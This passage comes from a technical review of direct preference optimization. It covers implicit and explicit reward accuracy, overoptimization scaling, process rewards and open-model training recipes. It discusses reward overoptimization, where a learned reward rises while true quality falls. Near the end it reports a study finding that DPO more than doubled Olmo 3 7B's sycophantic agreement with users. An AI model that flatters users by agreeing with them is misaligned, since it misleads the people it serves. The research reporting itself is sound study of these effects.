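| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The raw scores are below 50% probably because labelers tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower probabilities.

The large gaps overstate how badly training went. The ideal assumes perfect optimization on these same pairs, which the models may never have seen. It also treats unanimous labels as near-certain preferences (Chen and colleagues replaced α = 1 with a number slightly below 1), but with few labels per pair, unanimity is common even when people disagree.

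Comparing a model before and after DPO is more direct. On test pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, normalized accuracy fell from 51.8% to 51.4% for Tülu 2 and rose from 49.5% to 50.9% for Zephyr. With 1,000 pairs, neither change is distinguishable from noise.

Chen and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked how it ranked the training pairs, so unseen data cannot explain its ranking errors. The loss fell steadily during training and the implicit reward gaps widened. But when the validation loss reached its lowest point, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Further training corrected more of them, but by then the model had begun to overfit.

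They explain this with a short theorem. Let c be log(π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)), which is positive when the reference policy favors the rejected response. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most

−log σ(βc)

With β = 0.1, the loss has to fall from its initial 0.69 to 0.31 when c = 10, and to 0.007 when c = 50. Similarly, IPO's loss can be zero while the ranking is still wrong if c is above 1/(2β), which is 5 in this case.

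Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that DPO is badly suited to correcting the reference policy's rankings, but exact RLHF would leave many of the same errors, as the two-response example against Yang and colleagues' theorem showed. If 75% of labelers prefer y_w and β = 0.1, the optimum shifts the log-odds by 10 × log 3 ≈ 11, so a pair with c = 50 stays wrongly ranked. The hardest pairs to correct were also much longer than the easy ones.

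Low ranking accuracy therefore has at least two causes: training that stops far short of the optimum, and an optimum that keeps some of the reference policy's rankings. Ranking accuracy alone can't distinguish between them. However, models correct few rankings before they overfit, even though the ideal accuracies are much higher than the actual ones, which is good evidence for the first cause.

Higher ranking accuracy does not always come with a higher win rate. Early in the training of Pythia-2.8B, the two rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. Chen and colleagues then multiplied the reference policy's log-ratio in the loss by a factor γ between 0 and 2, where γ = 0 removes the reference from the loss. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when γ was large and the policy stayed near its starting point.

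### Implicit and explicit rewards on unfamiliar text

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues reported encouraging early results on how DPO generalizes to unfamiliar text compared with an explicit reward model, but called for a fuller study. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) carried one out in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained implicit and explicit rewards on the same comparisons, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and measured how often each ranked held-out pairs correctly. They trained each model on one of three datasets (UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena conversations) and tested it on that dataset and on five others it had not trained on.

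| Average over the nine combinations | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training dataset | 76.7% | 76.6% |
| Pairs from other datasets | 63.5% | 66.3% |

The explicit model won 52% of the individual comparisons on familiar data and more than 90% on unfamiliar data, where its advantage was as large as 7 points. It also won when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the responses changed, to ones from Llama-3-8B.

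Lin and colleagues tuned the learning rate and number of passes separately for each method, which makes this a fairer test than one with shared settings. The two methods fitted the training data about equally well, which is evidence that the gap between them didn't come from weak training or from a policy class too limited to fit the comparisons. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size, but here the gap appeared only when the text changed.

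For Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena, however, the implicit reward scored about a point higher than the explicit reward on two of the five unfamiliar datasets. It also scored higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by 60.1% to 56.3%. When the model was trained on UltraFeedback instead, the implicit reward scored lower on RewardBench, by 63.8% to 69.4%.

The difference matters when developers reuse the implicit reward to label new responses. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds of DPO. For each round, they sampled eight responses to each of many new prompts and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

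| Source of the labels | After first DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Explicit reward | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |

The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. Both rewards came from the same human comparisons, so the explicit model's extra gain comes from how it generalizes. The implicit reward still gave a small gain without a separate reward model.

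*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests whether reward models can follow diverse preferences, shows a wider gap between implicit and explicit rewards. The implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B, an open model trained with DPO, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model, reached 70.0%. When the task was to pick the best of several responses, the scores were 31.1% and 49.2%. An older Skywork model with the same base model as Tülu 3, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 64.7% on pairs, so the base model explains only part of the gap. Because these models were not trained on the same comparisons, the benchmark is weaker evidence about implicit rewards than the matched experiments of Lin and colleagues. It is mainly evidence against using an ordinary DPO model as a ready-made judge.

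### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to how each reward reads a response. An explicit reward model reads the whole response, forms a hidden vector h(x,y), and outputs its inner product with a learned vector a. One training step on a pair adds a multiple of

h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l)

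to a. Any other response whose hidden vector is closer to that of y_w than to that of y_l gains reward, even if it shares no words with y_w.

For an implicit reward, suppose that responses are single tokens and that training changes only the tokens' unembedding vectors u and not the prompt's hidden vector h(x). Then

log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) = (u_w − u_l)·h(x)

because the normalizing terms cancel. The gradient changes u_w and u_l and nothing else. If the data contain "Yes" and "No" but not "Sure" or "Never", the vectors for the last two never move. Both tokens always have the same implicit reward, and the accuracy on this pair is 50%, no better than guessing. Razin and colleagues prove this for any hidden vectors and any number of training steps. The explicit model can get the pair right if "Sure" has a hidden vector like that of "Yes".

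With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than guessing. When two tokens are both likely in the same position, raising the probability of one tends to lower that of the other. Training can therefore reduce the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response, an effect related to the likelihood displacement described earlier.

They tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Four hand-written responses expressed agreement, the preferred answer, and four expressed disagreement. Across four small models, both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were correct only about 2% of the time. Neither weak training nor a limited model can explain this, because the implicit rewards fit the training pairs perfectly. There were only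 eight distinct responses, but the explicit model generalized correctly from the same eight.

The larger experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For models trained on UltraFeedback, it tested a change of wording with responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated, and a change of domain with mathematics and code. For models trained on the mathematics dataset RewardMATH, it tested a change of wording with other mathematics problems, and a change of domain with chat and code.

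| Training data and test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback: familiar data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback: new wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback: new domain | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH: familiar data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH: new wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH: new domain | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The results on new wording fit the theory. The theory does not predict the third row, where implicit rewards did better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. That result also conflicts with the earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback had an implicit reward accuracy of 71.7% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, against 83.0% for the explicit reward. The two studies also disagree about familiar data, where Lin and colleagues found no gap on average. Differences in models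 and tuning may explain these disagreements. The sensitivity to wording is well established, but it is still unclear which method is more accurate in a new domain.

Razin and colleagues also test the idea that implicit rewards are worse because the model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the probability of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). In the earlier example of a rare proof, the closed-form optimum with β = 0.1 ranks every correct proof above every other text but almost never writes one.

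In one experiment, Pythia-1B learned to judge whether a path through a graph is a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every vertex once and returns to the start. On new graphs, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%, but the policy behind the implicit reward never produced a correct cycle. This weakens one reading of Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis that rewards are simpler to learn than policies. It does not refute their account of why two-stage training produces better policies, because a policy that recognizes cycles but can't write them is a poor policy.

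### Quality peaks early in training

High accuracy on existing pairs doesn't guarantee good text, because the policy may write responses unlike any in the data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this problem for two-stage RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimized policies against the second model, and tracked how the gold score changed. Optimizing too far leads to overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

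DPO suffers from overoptimization even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

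With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew. The 1-billion-parameter models reached high divergences and deteriorated almost at once. The larger models did better and deteriorated less, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. IPO also kept the divergence lower than DPO did at the same β, as its theory predicts. A smaller set of runs with Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's dialogue data showed the same pattern for DPO and SLiC.

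In runs with a small β, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of one pass over the data, then fell while the divergence kept growing. Each run had only a few saved checkpoints, so the true peak could have come sooner.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the results with a curve borrowed from Gao and colleagues:

win rate ≈ d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't favor this formula over the quadratic in d. Each win rate came from only 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points.

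If the policies were exact optima for the reward that GPT-4 judges by, their average reward could not fall as β got smaller, because the rate at which it increases with 1/β equals the variance of the reward under the policy, which is never negative. The hump therefore means that the implicit reward must be wrong about some of the responses that the policy moves toward. Too few comparisons, degenerate minima, or a difference between GPT-4's judgments and the labelers' could each cause this, and we can't tell from the curves which are responsible.

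The errors are hard to see during training. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between implicit reward accuracy and win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both. The loss didn't predict win rate any better. Many developers still watch implicit reward accuracy as they train, and the sample DPO code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns it as the only diagnostic besides the loss. Developers can use it to detect a bug or a failure to fit the data, but not to decide when to stop training.

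Length accounts for part of the problem. Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length alone predicted its implicit reward on the model's own samples much better for the smallest model and for policies held close to the reference. They suggest that models with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, rely on simple features. Adding a length penalty to the loss changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but didn't remove the decline.

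### Log-ratios as rewards for steps of reasoning

The best results for implicit rewards come from mathematics, where developers want a score for each step of a solution as well as the final answer. Labeling steps by hand is expensive. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several alternatives, such as guessing step labels from whether the final answer was correct or letting a model grade its own reasoning.

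Log-ratios offer another way to score individual steps. By the token-level version of the formula, a step's log-ratio under the closed-form optimum measures how much the step improves the prospects of a good ending, so nobody has to label the step.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) defines the reward of a whole solution as its log-ratio and trains the model to predict whether the final answer is correct. The model can then score individual steps without training on step labels. On MATH, several versions outperformed the baselines and took fewer resources to develop. An ordinary cross-entropy loss on correctness worked particularly well. Adding step labels from another dataset, Math-Shepherd, did not improve the results.

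This is evidence that log-ratios can carry useful information about quality. It is compatible with the failures on reworded text if the scored solutions resemble those in training. The paper's findings on data suggest they do, since training problems had to be relevant to the final task, and adding solutions per problem helped more than adding problems. But the method trains on correctness labels to produce a good scorer, so its success doesn't show that the log-ratios of an ordinary DPO chat model are equally useful.

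The scores for steps are also less reliable than the score for a whole solution. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits only the sum of log-ratios over the full solution, while the method later uses the sum over part of it. Two steps with log-ratios of 3 and −1 have the same total as two steps with 1 each, so the training label doesn't distinguish them, although the first pair gives a score of 3 halfway through and the second gives 1. The partial sums would be correct if the policy were the exact optimum, but this isn't guaranteed for a policy that has only learned to predict final answers.

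Measurements during DPO training suggest that the division of the implicit reward among tokens takes a long time to settle. *Se-DPO* (2026) compares the size of each token's implicit reward at successive checkpoints with its size at the end of training. The rank correlation rose during training, but the 20% of tokens with the largest rewards at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the 20% that had the largest at the end. The paper also proposes learning a separate weight for each token. In one run, the 20% of tokens with the largest weights early in training shared 33.6% of their members with the final top 20%, compared with the 20% expected from random selection.

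## What published training recipes keep and change

Developers of open models still train on losses built from the closed-form optimum, but their recipes rarely meet the derivation's conditions, and some break them by design. Early examples are Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3, both from 2024. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the institute's later models, including an Instruct version for ordinary chat and a Think version that reasons at length before answering. *Apertus 1.5* (October 2026) gives a detailed recipe.

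| Recipe | Loss and β | Source of the pairs | Supervised term | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | DPO with formatting tokens masked, β = 0.1 | Mostly the best models from earlier rounds, compared by people | 0.2 times the loss on preferred responses | Six |
| Tülu 3 | Length-normalized DPO, β = 5 | Several models, including the one in training, with GPT-4o as judge | None | One |
| *Olmo 3* | Length-normalized DPO, β = 5 | A strong model paired with a weak one; the Instruct version adds pairs judged by GPT-4.1 | None | One |
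| *Apertus 1.5*, 8B | Online DPO, β = 0.1 | 12 fresh samples per prompt, scored by a language model | None | One |
| *Apertus 1.5*, 70B | Length-normalized DPO, β = 25, then online DPO, β = 0.1 | 24 other models, then 8 fresh samples per prompt | None | Two stages |

### Where the pairs come from

For Llama 3, Meta relied mainly on its most recent comparisons. Its stated reason was the coverage argument, that these comparisons more closely matched the policy being trained. Lambert likewise says that responses from the model being trained help DPO adjust the right tokens, and cites Tülu 3 as a study of this.

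The Olmo 3 developers instead took the preferred response in most of their pairs from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. Nobody judges these pairs individually. The idea, called delta learning, is that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is. The developers tested several sources of pairs on a 7-billion-parameter Instruct model.

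| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 51.9 |
| Responses from an updated pool of models, ranked by a GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always used as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pairs | 60.4 |

Delta learning breaks two assumptions behind the closed-form optimal policy. It always labels the larger model's response as preferred, which the Bradley–Terry model can fit only with an infinite reward gap. Neither response comes from the policy being trained, so the data may poorly cover the responses that policy tends to produce. The formula therefore doesn't explain why these pairs work so well. The developers present this stage as contrastive learning that improves reasoning.

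The best evidence in these recipes that fresh samples help comes from instruction following. The Apertus developers' supervised 8B checkpoint scored 80.2 on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, before preference training. Training that checkpoint with offline DPO gave a score of 80.0, while training it with online DPO gave 86.1. The developers credit the gain to sampling from the current policy, though the two runs also used different losses and judges.

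When the developers trained an older 70B model on fresh samples with the 8B settings, its average response shrank from 280 to 160 tokens and its coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate and a larger β together prevented the drop in coding. Before training the final 70B model online, the developers ran offline DPO to restore the length of its answers. This offline step probably also improved coverage.

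### Length normalization changes what β means

Length-normalized DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log( π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − (β/|y_l|) log( π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

In this loss, a β of 5 multiplies the total log-ratio by only 0.01 for a 500-token response and by 0.0005 for a 10,000-token reasoning trace.

*Limite 1B* (2026), which uses the same loss with β = 5, normalizes by length because summed log-ratios make the margin grow with the number of tokens, so the reward gap between responses of different lengths partly reflects length instead of quality. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) normalizes for a similar reason: the model could otherwise have fitted the study's 447 style pairs by length alone.

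The substitution behind DPO survives this change if one adds the reference policy to the penalty that gave SimPO's loss. The penalty is then the policy's average of

(β/|y|) ( log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − 1 )

and the optimum is

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( |y| ( r(x,y) − λ(x) ) / β )

where λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Length now appears in the exponent. With β = 5, a reward 0.1 above λ multiplies the probability of a 100-token response by 7.4 and that of a 1,000-token response by almost 500 million. The loss removes length from the reward gap, yet its ideal optimum strongly favors long responses among those with rewards above λ.

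The Apertus developers compared the standard and length-normalized versions on an older 8B model. The best of 60 standard runs raised the average score by 4.1 points, with β = 0.05. The best length-normalized run raised it by 5.5 points, with β = 25, and larger values of β did worse. For a 500-token response, these two settings weight the log-ratio equally, since 25/500 is 0.05. The result favors normalization, but it doesn't establish that length bias explains the difference. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that normalization made a different variant of DPO much worse on two chat benchmarks, and links this to a lower effective β.

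Normalization also doesn't stop a model from learning to write more when the preferred responses are longer. For the chat part of the Olmo 3 Instruct data, the developers therefore limited the length difference within each pair to 100 tokens. The limit lowered some mathematics scores after DPO but led to a better model after reinforcement learning.

### Supervised terms and masked tokens

Meta added Llama 3's supervised term to counter likelihood displacement and preserve the format of the preferred responses. It also excluded formatting tokens, such as those that end a response, from the DPO loss. Meta had seen models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. It suspected that the cause was a conflict in the loss, which pushes the probabilities of these tokens up and down at once because they occur in both responses. Meta did not publish scores with and without either change.

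The later recipes in the table have no supervised term. One experiment with Olmo 3 suggests why a developer might leave it out. Further supervised training on the preferred responses lowered a 7B Think model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. The developers suspect that the model had already learned from better examples. If so, it may be harmless for these responses to become less probable, and a term that prevents this could make the model worse. However, the developers didn't test a small supervised term alongside DPO.

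*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) did test this combination on three models, using win rates on the original AlpacaEval benchmark.

| Model | DPO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.7% | 92.2% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 79.6% | 66.5% |

The supervised term helped one model and hurt two, so its value seems to depend on the model and the quality of the preferred responses.

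### Stopping early and resetting the reference

The Olmo 3 developers kept β at 5 and varied the learning rate and the number of pairs rather than training to the minimum of the loss, because scores peaked and then fell as training went on. Performance on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while performance on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, benefited from more. They cite Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues on the importance of stopping early. In this recipe, the amount of training largely controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, whereas in the derivation β controls this.

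Training in rounds changes the reference policy as well as the data. In each of Llama 3's six rounds, Meta trained a new supervised model and ran DPO from it. As in REBEL, this weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original model. Meta said it used recent data because it better matched the policy, so the benefit of moving further from the original model is an inference.

### A squared loss for reasoning models

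The closed-form optimum also appears in reinforcement learning for at least one family of reasoning models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) derives its loss from the formula, with the current policy π_t as the reference in each round. It samples several answers to a problem, scores them and minimizes

( r(x,y) − r̄(x) − τ log( π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ) )²

Here τ corresponds to β, and r̄ is the average reward of the sampled answers. The exact formula would have τ log Z(x) in place of r̄. The company's later model, Kimi K2, uses the same kind of loss.

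Using r̄ instead makes each update more cautious. Let u be π(y|x)/π_t(y|x), and suppose that the policy can be any distribution and that the loss is averaged over unlimited samples from π_t. Minimizing it subject to the probabilities adding up to one gives

log u + c u = ( r − r̄ ) / τ

for some c that is positive whenever rewards differ. This has the same form as the χPO equation, so replacing log Z with the average reward implicitly adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies this approximation.

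For example, suppose the current policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and τ = 0.1. The exact update would raise the success rate to 99.96%. The policy that minimizes the Kimi loss would succeed about 75% of the time.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that repeated exact updates converge to the original policy conditioned on the answer having the highest reward, so the final policy can still give different correct answers. If the original model writes one correct proof three times as often as another, the final policy does too.

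Most other open recipes for reasoning models use policy gradients instead. The Olmo 3 developers built their method on GRPO and removed the KL penalty because this allows larger updates and did not cause over-optimization or unstable training. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also reports runs with no KL term, on an NVIDIA model. The penalty helps keep the policy where a learned reward is accurate, which matters less when a program checks the answers. But with rewards of 0 and 1 and no penalty, every policy that writes only correct answers is optimal. The starting model and the optimizer then determine which of these policies training moves toward.

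### Preference losses alongside checkable rewards

Much of the training for mathematics, code and following precise instructions now uses reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, but many open recipes still include a preference loss. Scores for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct after each training stage show what that stage contributes.

| Benchmark | Supervised training | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
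|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO accounts for all of the net gain in chat, and reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gain in mathematics. This second stage also included chat prompts that a language model scored, so not all of its rewards were checkable.

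The stages also build on each other. The 7B Think model averaged 70.1 after supervised training, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added and 74.1 with both. *Thomson* (2026) also uses DPO to prepare a research agent for later reinforcement learning. Its pairs compare two possible next steps after the same history, at points that affect the rest of the task. The Apertus developers put preference training after reinforcement learning instead, and it raised the 8B model's IFEval score from 85.8 to 89.6.

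NVIDIA's models combine both approaches too. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes running GRPO on many kinds of tasks at once, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning matched or beat even a heavily trained supervised model. According to Lambert, the Nemotron 3 recipe also has an offline stage that combines DPO with another preference loss, and Liquid AI's LFM2 uses length-normalized DPO before a final stage of reinforcement learning. Lambert regards DPO as a path to a good model but not the best one, and thinks most labs have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

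### Gaps in the published evidence

Developers choose which experiments to publish, and most reports concentrate on benchmark averages, which can hide side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. The effect persisted through reinforcement learning. It was stronger with delta-learning pairs alone than with GPT-judged pairs alone, so the data that improved average scores also made sycophancy worse.

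Few ablations change only one variable. The Olmo 3 comparison of training stages uses one evaluation run per stage. In the offline Apertus data, the judge model also generated 21.6% of the preferred responses, and the developers say they cannot rule out that it was biased toward its own responses.

Final recipes can also include repairs to a particular run. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that a 13B model received two more rounds of reinforcement learning after the first left it behind an earlier version in mathematics. Some settings are uncertain even for this unusually open project. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that the logged configurations of the reinforcement learning runs are not public, and that the learning rates in the experiment names differ from those in the commands.

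Much less is known about how closed models are trained. OpenAI offers DPO to its customers, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used that service to train GPT-4.1 mini with values of β from 0.05 to 2. But this doesn't show whether OpenAI uses DPO for its own models. We can therefore learn little from the published recipes about how common these losses are at the leading laboratories.
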